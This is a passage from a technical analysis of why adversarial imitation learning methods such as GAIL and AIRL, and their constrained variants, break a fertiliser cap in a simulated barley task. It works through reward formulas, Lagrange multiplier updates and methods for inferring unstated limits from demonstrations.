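GAIL's reward is never negative, so once the learner matches the expert elsewhere, a forbidden dose loses only the 0.69 an ordinary decision would earn. A season of 150 decisions earns about 104, so one violation loses 0.7% of the season's reward. By comparison, Solow and colleagues' potato policies lost 10,000 points for each violation. Under GAIL, the learner also loses the same 0.69 for a harmless departure from the expert's behaviour, such as watering at a stage when the expert never does. BC's log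 loss also fails to distinguish violations from harmless departures.

AIRL's published reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), equals ln(ρ_E/ρ_L) with the best classifier. This reward falls without bound as ρ_E approaches zero, so AIRL could in principle penalise a forbidden dose far more heavily than GAIL. A research brief from OpenTrain divides adversarial imitation into estimating the ratio ρ_E/ρ_L and converting it into a reward. Most research has gone into the estimate. The barley results suggest that a harsher conversion is not enough to prevent violations, because AIRL had nearly seven times as many violation-days as GAIL.

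### The reward inside AIRL's classifier

GAIL's classifier is an ordinary network whose output becomes useless as a guide to the expert's aims once training succeeds, since it is then ½ for every decision. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave AIRL's classifier a special form:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's policy gives to the action. The program can calculate this, so only f has to be learned. If the learner becomes identical to the expert, D is again ½ everywhere, but that now requires exp(f) to equal π_E(a|s), the expert's probability of taking the action. So f = ln π_E(a|s), which still reflects the expert's preferences.

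This f mixes the immediate reward of an action with everything that follows from it. A dose of nitrogen in May might score well because of the harvest in August. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split f into parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The term g estimates the reward, and h is a *shaping term* that moves credit between days. Over a whole season the shaping terms almost cancel, because the h(s′) that the formula adds on one day is the h(s) that it subtracts on the next. Shaping therefore changes when the learner receives reward but not which policy is best.

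Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant has no effect when every episode has the same length. In a test on random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward under new rules of movement was optimal.

### Does the proof apply to a fertiliser limit?

The proof requires both the true reward and g to depend only on the state. Yield meets this requirement, but a penalty for each violation-day does not, because it depends on both the state (a total of 20 kg) and the action (another dose). A designer could instead penalise every day on which the total is above 20 kg. That penalty would depend only on the state, but an overdose in May would be penalised far more than one in July.

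Restricting g can also make AIRL worse at imitating the expert. On a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted g, about the same as the expert's 1,811, but only 892 with a g that depended on the state alone. Fu and colleagues mainly used the unrestricted version when they wanted only to imitate the expert well. In the small random problems, though, a policy trained on the unrestricted reward under new rules did only slightly better than random. Solow and colleagues do not say which version they used.

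The environment must also be deterministic, so that each action in a state leads to exactly one next state. The running totals meet this condition, but the crop and soil do not, because they depend on the weather.

The third condition in the proof is that a chain of links connects every pair of states, where two states are linked if some other state can lead to either of them in one step. A growing season fails this condition because a field on day 10 can lead only to day 11, so no chain connects a day-11 state with a day-12 state. The failure is less serious if the states within each day are still connected, because the recovered reward can then be wrong only by an amount that depends on the day, and every policy collects the same total error over a season of fixed length.

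The most serious problem is that the proof assumes training has succeeded. It describes the f that AIRL reaches when the learner and the expert are identical. The barley learner was still very different from the expert, so the proof implies nothing about the reward its network had learned.

Even successful training could not recover the size of the penalty. In the earlier example, the expert never dosed in 1,000 recorded days at the limit, which showed only that its daily chance of dosing was below about 0.3%. For AIRL, that supports an f of at most ln 0.003, or −5.8. An expert trained with a penalty of 10,000 and one trained with 20,000 would leave the same recordings. If a grower used the recovered reward to train a policy for a field where extra nitrogen was worth more, the gain from dosing could outweigh such a small penalty.

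The true penalty may also be hard to fit because it is a sharp step, while a neural network's output changes continuously with its inputs and cannot be infinitely low. This should be manageable with 2 kg doses. The last permitted dose comes at a total of 18 kg and the first forbidden one at 20 kg, so the output can change over a 2 kg gap. If the expert doses on 10% of days at 18 kg, f needs to fall from −2.3 to −5.8 or below across that gap, which an ordinary network can easily fit. Smaller doses would make the step harder to fit, as would a gradient penalty, a common way of stabilising the classifier by discouraging steep changes in its output.

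### Overdoses as training data

A network can represent the step at 20 kg and still never learn it. The expert's recordings include doses at 18 kg but none at 20 kg, and the absence of a decision is not a training example. The classifier learns that a dose at 20 kg is wrong only when the learner applies one and the program labels it as the learner's. Until then, the classifier extrapolates from similar decisions, and the most similar one is a permitted dose at 18 kg.

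This makes learning a hard limit self-defeating, because the classifier has fewer overdoses to learn from as the learner's behaviour improves. In the imitation library's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* example, the program stores 2,048 of the learner's decisions at a time, or about 14 barley seasons. A learner with one violation-day every 20 seasons would put an average of 0.7 overdoses into that store, and about half of the rounds would have none.

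The classifier can also lose what it has learned. Fu and colleagues found that the learned reward tends to describe only the current policy, because it can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier one. They partly solved this by also training the classifier on decisions from the previous 20 rounds. By default, the imitation library uses only the latest batch. A learner could therefore stop overdosing, so that overdoses disappear from the training data, and start again several rounds later when the classifier's output at 20 kg has drifted upwards. Nobody has shown that this happened in barley, but it could have if Solow and colleagues kept the default.

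DAgger avoids the problem by asking the expert what to do at 20 kg. GAIL has to learn by trial and error which actions bring its occupancy closer to the expert's, as Ho and Ermon acknowledge.

### A reward that keeps changing

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a fixed reward. In GAIL and AIRL, the reward comes from a classifier that changes every round, so the same dose may earn 0.3 in one round and 0.9 in the next. PPO also relies on a running estimate of future reward, which goes out of date whenever the classifier changes. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that rewards generated this way may be unstable.

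Adversarial methods also need many practice decisions. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can take up to 25 million decisions to settle on simulated robot tasks, though using PPO instead of TRPO reduced this to about 10 million in one case. Their own method needs about a tenth as many decisions on average, because it also trains on stored decisions from earlier rounds. The worked imitation example for GAIL runs for only 20,000 decisions so that it finishes quickly, and a note in the code gives 800,000 as the number needed to match the expert.

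For barley, 20,000 decisions would cover only about 130 seasons. At the speed Solow and colleagues measured for maize, simulating 800,000 decisions would take about half an hour, and 10 million about six hours. Too little training is therefore a plausible fault, and it would be quick to fix.

The time horizon, which is how far ahead the method looks when it evaluates actions, needs tuning as well as the training time. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) show in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the horizon controls the complexity of the policies the method can produce, and that a suitable horizon reduces overfitting when demonstrations are few. They recommend learning the horizon together with the reward, and choose it by testing candidates on demonstrations held back from training. In AIRL, the discount factor sets the horizon. A learner with a short horizon can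 still detect a limit on inputs, because the running total shows whether today's dose is forbidden, but it might fail to save part of its allowance for later in the season.

BC's better result in barley is less surprising than Solow and colleagues found it. Ho and Ermon's GAIL beat BC on most of nine control tasks and almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones, but Ho and Ermon kept only about 50 decisions from each recording. Kostrikov and colleagues, who used the same set-up, state that BC is competitive with GAIL when the recordings are complete, as the barley learners' 100 seasons were.

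It is harder to explain why AIRL did worse than GAIL. The two performed about equally well on Fu and colleagues' four benchmark tasks, so published results gave no reason to expect such a gap in violation-days. However, those benchmarks had no hard limit. Before adding a cost term to GAIL, Shao and colleagues tested imitation of experts with limited costs and also found that leading methods copied them poorly.

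### Longer seasons and stray doses

GAIL's positive rewards can also lead the learner to prolong an episode. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two rooms and a goal. The expert goes from room 1 to room 2 and then to the goal. A learner can instead return to room 1 and repeat the first step before finishing. The backward step earns nothing, because the expert never takes it, but the repeated step earns another 0.69. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour earns 2.44, while the expert's route earns 1.78.

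The effect can be large even when the classifier has learned nothing. On a simulated hopping robot, where the episode ends if the robot falls, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at ½ for every decision. The learner still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright earned more reward. AIRL can have the opposite bias. The classifier can easily tell an untrained learner from the expert, so AIRL's published reward starts out mostly negative, and the learner may end episodes early to avoid further penalties.

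The length of a barley season depends mainly on temperature, so the policy has little effect on season length unless it kills the crop. The imitation library stops with an error if episode lengths vary while GAIL or AIRL is training, unless the user disables the check. Either the barley seasons all had the same length or Solow and colleagues disabled the check. The sign of the reward is probably not the main cause of the violations, but a list of season lengths would settle the question.

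An *entropy bonus* causes stray doses more directly. This extra reward for varied actions stops a policy from settling on one action too early. If the bonus has weight c and only today's reward matters, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/c), where r is the action's reward. In GAIL, a forbidden dose earns 0.69 less than an ordinary decision, so with c = 0.1 each forbidden dose size is about 0.1% as likely as the ordinary decision. With four forbidden sizes, the chance of a violation is about 0.4% a day, or about 14% over 40 days at the limit. With c = 0.01, the chance is negligible.

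Published weights cover this whole range. Ho and Ermon used no bonus on eight of their tasks and a weight of 0.001 on the other. Fu and colleagues used 0.1 on three tasks and 1.0 on another. Solow and colleagues do not report their weight.

### A missing term in the library's AIRL

AIRL's published reward for the policy is f − ln π(a|s). The −ln π(a|s) term acts as an entropy bonus with a weight of 1, because it is larger for actions the policy rarely takes. The source code on imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* page includes this term in the classifier but gives PPO only f as its reward.

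The omission changes which policy gets the most reward. Suppose the expert applies nitrogen on 10% of similar days and nothing on the other 90%, and that f has reached its ideal values, ln 0.1 = −2.3 for nitrogen and ln 0.9 = −0.1 for nothing. With the published reward, a learner that copies these percentages gets zero from either action, so training favours neither. With f alone, applying nothing gets 2.2 more on each of these days, so PPO moves the learner away from the expert's percentages and towards the expert's most common action.

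Two things can counteract this. Falling behind on nitrogen takes the learner to states the expert rarely visits, where f is lower. PPO's entropy bonus would also restore the missing term, exactly if its weight were 1 and partly if it were smaller. It is unknown whether these effects were enough in barley.

This omission only partly fits AIRL's nutrient use. Favouring common actions, as the omission would make AIRL do, could explain its excess nitrogen, since nitrogen was the expert's most used nutrient. But it should also have reduced phosphorus, the least used, more than potassium, and AIRL's phosphorus was 56% below the expert's while its potassium was 70% below. The omission also cannot explain GAIL's excess potassium.

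### The right total and the wrong nutrients

The published averages are enough to test whether GAIL and AIRL naturally match the expert's total amount of fertiliser but get the mix of nutrients wrong.

Suppose GAIL's classifier used only how often each policy applies each nutrient, and that doses were about the same size on average. Using the barley averages, the reward would be ln(1 + 16.53/8.93) = 1.05 for a nitrogen dose, 0.55 for a potassium dose and 0.50 for a phosphorus dose, so the learner could have raised its reward by switching from potassium to nitrogen. The same calculation with AIRL's published reward gives −0.56 for nitrogen and +1.19 for potassium, so AIRL's learner should have switched from nitrogen to potassium.

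Neither mixture is therefore a stable end point of the published methods. Even a weak classifier could have distinguished both learners from the expert, and its rewards would have pushed each learner towards the right mixture. Either the classifiers had not learned to do this, or PPO had not yet responded, or the rewards fluctuated too much for PPO to settle. In the library's AIRL, the missing term could also be the cause.

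Training may have corrected the total amount of fertiliser before the choice of nutrient, which could explain why the totals were right. An untrained policy would apply more than 500 kg in a season of 150 decisions, because 12 of its 16 actions apply fertiliser, in doses that were probably 2, 4, 6 and 8 kg. The expert applied 37 kg, so the classifier should first detect that the learner fertilises far too often, whatever the nutrient. The wrong choice of nutrient is harder to detect. If all doses were 2 kg, GAIL's mixture was wrong by only about four doses a season. If training stopped once the total was right, the policy would keep whatever bias towards one nutrient it happened to have.

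This explanation is conjecture, but it fits the figures and would account for the two learners overusing different nutrients. For each possible cause, the table lists what is known and what would have to be true for it to matter in barley.

| Possible cause | What is known | Conjecture about barley | Run that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little training or poor settings | The final mixtures were still easy to tell from the expert's | More training would correct the mixture | Train for 10 million decisions and save the policy at intervals |
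| Chance | The results show no repeated training runs | The favoured nutrient changes from run to run | Train ten learners from different starting weights |
| Forgotten overdoses | The library's default keeps only the latest batch | Violations disappear and then return | Keep the last 20 batches |
| Missing term in AIRL | The library's reward omits −ln π(a\|s) | AIRL overuses common doses | Restore the term |
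| Entropy bonus | A weight of 0.1 can keep forbidden doses alive | Some violations were random stray doses | Compare several weights, including zero |
| Season length | Reward sign can favour longer or shorter episodes | The learner changed the length of its seasons | Record the lengths |

To find out whether the classifier or PPO failed, a researcher could also freeze the final GAIL policy and train a new classifier to tell its decisions from the expert's. If the new classifier gave nitrogen doses much higher scores than the old one did, the problem was in the old classifier. If the old one already scored them correctly, the problem was in how PPO responded to the scores.

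The repeated runs should come first, because they are needed to tell whether AIRL's nitrogen results and GAIL's potassium results need separate explanations. Ten runs of each method, at 10 million decisions each, would take about five days of simulation on one machine and less on several. Ho and Ermon suggest starting GAIL from a policy already trained by BC. GAIL would then begin with nearly the right mixture, and training would probably be shorter.

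More training could correct the mixture long before it removed the violations. The wrong nutrients account for about four decisions in every 150. To break the limit in only 1% of seasons, GAIL could make at most about one forbidden decision in 15,000, and each of these is worth less than a point of its reward.

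## Imitation with a known cost: penalties and multipliers

GAIL's reward penalises a forbidden dose no more than a harmless departure from the expert's behaviour. A designer who can calculate the cost of each decision can correct this by adding that cost to the training objective. This cost is easy to calculate for fertiliser because the simulator already keeps the totals.

Shao and colleagues developed three methods for cases in which the program can measure the cost but nobody has stated the limit. One of their examples is an electric vehicle with sensors for battery level and temperature but no record of the safe range for either. The methods use the expert's average cost in the recordings as the upper limit on the learner's average cost.

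### Adding the cost to GAIL

The learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure while keeping to this expected-cost constraint. Let J_L be the learner's average cost per episode and J_E the expert's. The objective is GAIL's with one extra term:

L = E_L[ln D] + E_E[ln(1 − D)] + λ(J_L − J_E) − βH

E_L and E_E are averages over the learner's and the expert's decisions. D is the classifier's probability that a decision came from the learner, as in Ho and Ermon's version. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its actions are, and β is the weight on it. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight on cost. Training adjusts the policy to make L smaller, and adjusts the classifier and λ to make L larger. While the learner's cost is higher than the expert's, λ rises and the policy gains more from reducing its cost. Once the learner's cost is lower, λ falls towards zero, where the method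 becomes ordinary GAIL.

Each round has five steps:

1. The policy runs for 2,000 decisions. The program records the cost of each one and its reward from the classifier, −ln D.
2. Two value networks estimate future reward and future cost. From these the program calculates each action's *advantages*, A_r and A_d, which are how much more reward and cost it leads to than the policy's average action in that state.
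3. TRPO shifts the policy towards actions with a high A_r − λA_d.
4. The value networks train on the new results, and then the classifier trains on the new decisions and the expert's.
5. The multiplier changes by λ ← λ + α(J_L − J_E), where α is a step size.

The policy thus responds to the classifier and the multiplier from the round before.

The *meta-gradient* variant splits each batch of decisions into 70% for training and 30% for validation. It makes the usual updates on the training data, then adjusts λ again on the validation data to reduce the average of (A_r − λd)², where A_r is a decision's reward advantage and d is its cost. If d is 1 for unsafe decisions and 0 for the rest, this average is smallest when λ equals the mean reward advantage of the unsafe decisions. The adjustment therefore moves the penalty towards the amount that cancels the learner's average gain from unsafe decisions.

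The *alternating-gradient* variant has no multiplier. It trains the policy only on the imitation reward while the learner's average cost is no higher than the expert's, and only to reduce the cost otherwise.

### A limit given as a number

Cheng, Shen and colleagues had already added a multiplier to GAIL in *Prescribed Safety Performance Imitation Learning From a Single Expert Dataset* (2023). Their method, LGAIL, replaces J_E in the formula with a fixed limit that the user chooses, so the user can train policies for several limits from the same recordings.

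This suits a legal cap, which is a published number. The barley expert averaged 16.5 kg of nitrogen under a limit of 20 kg, so a learner held to the expert's average would lose 3.5 kg of its allowance. If the expert had averaged 25 kg, the same rule would have let the learner exceed the limit by 5 kg.

### Results on twelve robot tasks

Shao and colleagues tested their methods on six Safety Gym tasks, in which robots reach goals or press buttons among hazards, and six MuJoCo tasks, in which simulated bodies run, walk, hop or swim. Every unsafe step had a cost of 1. In MuJoCo, a step was unsafe if, for example, the body moved too fast or used too much force. The experts learned by constrained reinforcement learning but still averaged 45 to 653 unsafe steps per episode. The learners had ten recordings per task, and each method had five training runs.

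The comparison included BC, GAIL, LGAIL and IQ-Learn, which uses no classifier and learns a single function that represents both the reward and the policy. The table summarises the published results for the 12 tasks.

| Method | Tasks on which its average cost exceeded the expert's | Largest excess, relative to the expert's cost | Mean reward, relative to the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 7 | 146% | 57% |
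| GAIL | 12 | 72% | 83% |
| IQ-Learn | 3 | 76% | 9% |
| LGAIL | 8 | 18% | 70% |
| Basic multiplier | 7 | 19% | 73% |
| Meta-gradient | 6 | 7% | 75% |
| Alternating gradient | 5 | 3% | 65% |

GAIL exceeded the expert's cost on every task, by between 2% and 72%. The worst case was HalfCheetah, a running robot, where GAIL averaged 392 more unsafe steps than the expert's 548. IQ-Learn exceeded the expert's cost on only three tasks, by 21%, 40% and 76%, but it hardly performed the others. Its reward stayed below 36% of the expert's and was zero on four tasks.

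Adding the cost removed most of GAIL's excess, for a moderate loss of reward. The alternating gradient had the smallest excesses, and the meta-gradient had the highest mean reward of the three new methods. (Shao and colleagues prefer the meta-gradient, partly because of a score that combines reward and cost. The published scores do not follow from the formula they give, which for GAIL on HalfCheetah yields about 0.09, compared with −5.91 in their table.)

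No method with a cost term stayed within the cost limit on all 12 tasks. Small excesses are unsurprising, since a multiplier pushes the average cost towards the limit and weakens once the average is below it. LGAIL's excesses are harder to explain, because Shao and colleagues set its limit at 90% of the cost of the lowest-cost expert episode, and it still exceeded the expert's average on eight tasks. They were testing a rival method, so they may have tuned LGAIL less than their own.

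Even complying perfectly with the constraint would not have made these learners safe, because it allows as many unsafe steps as the expert took.

### Closeness to the expert as the constraint

Papadopoulos and Vouros also use a multiplier, but their method, SCOPIL, needs no cost function. The learner receives the reward for the task, which for barley could be yield, and has to stay close to the demonstrations while maximising it:

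maximise J(π) + H(π) subject to D_KL(π_E ‖ π) ≤ δ

J is the expected reward, and D_KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how badly the learner's policy π predicts the actions of the expert's policy π_E. For a deterministic expert, this divergence equals BC's log loss per decision. SCOPIL therefore combines reinforcement learning with BC, and the multiplier sets their relative weight. The multiplier rises while the log loss, minus an entropy term, is above δ. A second multiplier keeps the policy's entropy near a target, so Papadopoulos and Vouros call the procedure *double dual gradient descent*.

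They justify the objective by treating control as a problem of probabilistic inference. Each step has two yes-or-no variables: whether the action was optimal, and whether it satisfied the constraints. The probability of being optimal is exp(r), where r is the reward, and the expert's occupancy ρ_E serves as evidence about the constraints. In a deterministic environment, if every step was both optimal and compliant, the probability of a whole run is proportional to

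∏ₜ ρ_E(sₜ, aₜ) exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

A policy fitted to this distribution would obey a hard limit. The expert never doses at 20 kg, so ρ_E is zero for that decision, and any season with even one overdose has probability zero.

The algorithm optimises a much less strict objective than the one the derivation supports. Nobody knows ρ_E exactly, so Papadopoulos and Vouros replace that part of the objective with D_KL(π_E ‖ π), which they can estimate from the recordings. This divergence is large when the learner fails to do what the expert did, but it hardly changes when the learner gives a small probability to something the expert never did. BC can overdose for the same reason.

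The tests used a game in which the player tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole. In the simplest version, with one line and one circle to avoid, SCOPIL averaged 0.09 violations per game, compared with 1.99 for reinforcement learning without demonstrations and 1.54 for a method that infers the cost from demonstrations. With seven circles and two lines, SCOPIL averaged 1.71. The 40 demonstrations for that version contained only two violations in total, so nearly all of SCOPIL's violations were not copied from them.

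It is unclear how much the adjustable multiplier helped. In the simple version, a fixed multiplier gave 0.15 violations per game and the adjustable one gave 0.09, but this difference is smaller than the spread between training runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros leave hard constraints to future work. On a barley field, rewarding yield would also, unlike pure imitation, give the learner a reason to exceed the limit.

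### When the constraints cannot all hold

A multiplier works only if some policy can satisfy the constraint. If none can, the excess never reaches zero and the multiplier keeps rising throughout training. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, argue that infeasible problems arise naturally when designers impose several constraints on recorded behaviour.

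In one example, a simulated car must stop for a pedestrian who suddenly steps out, while keeping its total acceleration below 2.5 in the simulation's units. To stop within distance x from speed v, the car must brake at v²/(2x). At a speed of 1.8 and a distance of 0.5, that is 3.24, so no action satisfies both constraints. Deleting recordings of such cases would remove the examples of emergencies, which the car most needs.

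Their method ranks the constraints. It uses an *augmented Lagrangian*, which adds a penalty on the square of each excess to the usual multiplier term. The penalty weight for the pedestrian constraint stays at 15, while the weight for acceleration starts at 5 and shrinks every round. As the ratio of the two weights approaches zero, the policy approaches the solution of a problem with three levels:

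1. Satisfy the pedestrian constraint exactly.
2. Among the policies that do, exceed the acceleration limit as little as possible.
3. Among those, imitate the expert as closely as possible.

Andrews and colleagues compared how often four drivers hit the pedestrian. The expert did so in 18% of runs. A cloned policy with only the acceleration limit did so in 31%, because it could not brake hard enough. Weighting both constraints equally reduced the rate to 14%, and the version that ranked them had no collisions in 2,000 runs.

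The proof requires a convex problem, but training a neural network is not convex. The program also checks the constraints only at the recorded states, so a policy that reaches other states may violate them. The toy experiment shows that the method can still work under these conditions, but not how often it would work in a harder task.

A fertiliser cap alone cannot cause this kind of conflict, because a policy can always apply nothing. A conflict could arise if a contract also required a yield that the field cannot reach with 20 kg of nitrogen. The designer would then rank the cap higher and let the policy miss the yield by as little as possible. Ranking would also help with recordings from a grower who worked under an older 30 kg limit. The grower's timing is still worth copying, but because imitation ranks lowest, the policy would depart from the recordings wherever they break the new cap.

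### One update on the barley field

Two costs are possible for barley, kilograms applied and violation-days. Suppose the cost is kilograms of nitrogen, the limit is 20, and the learner currently behaves like the barley AIRL policy, which averaged 28.93 kg. Using the starting multiplier of 0.01 and step size of 0.05 from Shao and colleagues, the update is

λ ← 0.01 + 0.05 × (28.93 − 20) ≈ 0.46.

(They used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so their first change would be only about 0.05.) A 2 kg dose now incurs a penalty of 2 × 0.46 = 0.92, more than the 0.69 that an ordinary decision earns, so the learner will cut back on nitrogen. But the penalty per kilogram is the same for the first dose of the season, which the crop needs, as for a dose at 20 kg.

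Now take potassium and the barley GAIL policy, which averaged 19.87 kg:

λ ← 0.01 + 0.05 × (19.87 − 20) ≈ 0.004

After one more round like this, λ would reach zero and stay there, because the constraint is satisfied. This policy still exceeded a limit in five or six of its 15 seasons, mainly the potassium limit.

Matching the expert's average would not solve the problem either. If a learner's nitrogen totals had the expert's average of 16.53 kg and standard deviation of 3.3 kg but followed a bell curve, they would exceed 20 kg in about 15% of seasons. The expert's totals apparently stayed below the limit.

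The designer also needs a separate multiplier for each nutrient. AIRL had the worst violations but applied slightly less fertiliser in total than the expert, so a single cost based on the total would have classed it as compliant.

Violation-days are a better cost, because an average of zero means that every season complies. AIRL had 4.53 per season and the expert none, so the first update gives

λ ← 0.01 + 0.05 × (4.53 − 0) ≈ 0.24.

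This penalty applies only to forbidden doses. It can greatly reduce violations by a policy whose stray doses come from an entropy bonus. In the earlier example with a bonus weight of 0.1, the chance of a violation over 40 days at the limit was about 14%. An extra penalty of 0.24 per forbidden dose would reduce it to about 1.5%.

Further progress would be slow. The excess is never negative, so λ can only rise, but it rises in proportion to the violations, which are becoming rare. At one violation-day every 20 seasons, λ rises by an average of 0.0025 per round, so raising it by 1 would take 400 rounds, or 800,000 decisions. A softmax policy's average excess also never reaches exactly zero, so λ never settles, as happens when no policy can satisfy the constraint.

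### Why the cost swings around the limit

Besides relying on averages, these methods can be unstable. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the instability with control theory. The usual update is a form of *integral control*: it adds up past excesses, so the multiplier lags behind the cost.

Suppose the learner's average nitrogen falls from 28.93 kg to 24, 20 and then 14 kg over successive rounds. With a limit of 20 kg, the multiplier after each round is 0.46, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.36. It is at its highest when the learner reaches the limit, so the learner keeps cutting nitrogen below it. The multiplier then falls until nitrogen climbs past the limit again.

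Stooke and colleagues make the multiplier respond to the present and the trend as well as the past:

λ = K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D ΔJ

Here e is the current excess, Σe is the sum of excesses so far, ΔJ is the latest rise in cost, and the three K values are weights. The first term reacts immediately, and the last term reacts while the cost is still rising towards the limit. On a task with a four-legged robot, this *PID* update damped swings that lasted throughout training with the ordinary update.

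The PID update does not reliably keep costs under the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on eight tasks with two cost limits each and ten runs per setting. Average cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 settings with the ordinary update and in 7 with the PID version, though they tried only one set of PID weights and left out the trend term. Neither method was consistently better. Some runs also exceeded the limit even when the average did not. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 25, the PID version's cost averaged 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some runs must have been over the limit.

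*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a network to set a different multiplier for each state. For fertiliser, this could penalise a dose heavily at 20 kg and not at all at 5 kg. But such a network makes the multipliers oscillate more, and it can over-penalise safe states close to dangerous ones, such as a permitted dose at 18 kg. The paper adds a quadratic penalty to steady the network.

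For barley, oscillation is the lesser problem because training takes place in a simulator, where violations do no harm, and the designer can save the policy after every round and keep one that complies. Identifying a compliant policy takes hundreds of test seasons, far more than one training batch provides. The larger problem is that even a steadier multiplier would enforce the limit only on average. Sootla and colleagues compared the PID update with the ordinary one and found that the PID update made training steadier but led to similar final results.

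### Stricter targets and a remaining budget

Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. This would help, but the extra margin could use up much of the allowance. GAIL's potassium had a standard deviation of 4.29 kg. If its totals followed a bell curve, keeping 99% of seasons below 20 kg would require an average of about 10 kg, well under the expert's 14.5 kg. LGAIL's results in the robot tests also show that a stricter target does not guarantee a lower cost.

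Another option is to constrain the bad seasons directly. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues) modifies GAIL so that the learner does at least as well as the expert on a measure of risk, not only on average. This is closer to what a cap requires, but risk constraints can still allow violations. When Sootla and colleagues limited the average cost of the worst runs, a significant number of runs still went over budget.

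Adding the remaining budget to the state deals with the cause more directly, since the policy can then use most of its budget and stop. The barley learners already saw their running totals but had no penalty for ignoring them. A designer could run GAIL inside the *Sauté RL* layer, which would replace the classifier's reward with a large penalty whenever a total exceeds its limit. Unlike a multiplier, this penalty does not shrink when average use is below the limit.

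Sootla and colleagues tested the layer on tasks with a known reward, not on imitation. Applying it to barley would need care because they did not treat several constraints at once, and barley has three nutrient limits and one for water. The penalty must also suit the scale of the reward. GAIL's ordinary reward of 0.69 is on a similar scale to the costs in their double-pendulum test, where very large penalties worked slightly less well.

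The layer is also useful to growers who face different caps. Sootla and colleagues trained one policy, with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, that worked with budgets of 40, 60 and 80 without retraining. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) presents a method that adjusts the starting budget as training proceeds, which can reduce violations during training.

A designer can combine a budget with a multiplier. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method from 2023 that puts the budget in the state and also adapts the penalty with a multiplier. In barley, the multiplier could then raise the penalty for violation-days, while the policy could use the running totals to determine when that penalty applies. Violations would still be possible unless the program blocks forbidden doses or projects them back to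 allowed ones.

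## Inferring an unstated limit from demonstrations

Penalty and multiplier methods need a cost function that a program can calculate, but sometimes nobody has written the limit down. For example, a grower may hold nitrogen to 20 kg because of an old agreement with a water company, while the recordings contain only the doses. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses experts' demonstrations to try to infer the implicit constraints they follow (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

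The main clue to an unstated limit is reward that the expert passed up. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) give the example of an expert that reaches its goal by the longer of two bridges because there is a lion on the shorter one. A learner that knows the reward for arriving quickly, but not about the lion, can infer that the expert had to avoid the shorter bridge. Methods of this kind start with the reward and infer the constraint from behaviour, whereas AIRL infers the reward.

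### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that an expert produces a season ξ with probability

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

if ξ obeys the set of constraints C, and never produces it otherwise. R(ξ) is the season's reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the seasons that C allows. The expert therefore favours high rewards but need not be perfect.

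The rewards of the demonstrations do not depend on C, so the demonstrations are most probable under the constraints that make Z(C) smallest without forbidding any demonstration. In effect, the method forbids the behaviour that would be most likely from an unconstrained expert but is absent from the demonstrations.

If constraints can take any form, the best answer is to forbid every decision that is absent from the recordings. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time:

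1. Calculate how an expert with this reward and the constraints found so far would behave.
2. For each candidate constraint that no demonstration breaks, calculate how much of that behaviour it would rule out.
3. Add the candidate that rules out the most.
4. Repeat until the next constraint barely improves the fit.

They tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found constraints of all three kinds they had included, on places, actions and terrain features. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and the expert would rarely have made that move anyway. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three free squares as forbidden.

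Every demonstration has to comply with the inferred limit, so a single season at 22 kg would rule out a limit of 20 kg, no matter how many other seasons stopped at 20 kg.

### What 100 barley seasons reveal about the limit

If the highest nitrogen total in 100 demonstrations is 18 kg, any limit of 18 kg or more fits the data, because no demonstration exceeds it. With doses of 2 kg, only the limits 18, 20, 22 kg and so on differ in practice.

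The reward can help choose between them. Let q be the share of seasons that an expert with a 20 kg limit would finish at 20 kg, given how much the last dose adds to the reward. The chance that none of the 100 seasons finishes at 20 kg is then (1 − q)¹⁰⁰.

| Share of seasons expected to reach 20 kg (q) | Chance of seeing none in 100 seasons |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

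The recordings nearly rule out a 20 kg limit if the last dose is valuable enough for q to be 10%, but they contain almost no information about that limit if q is 0.1%.

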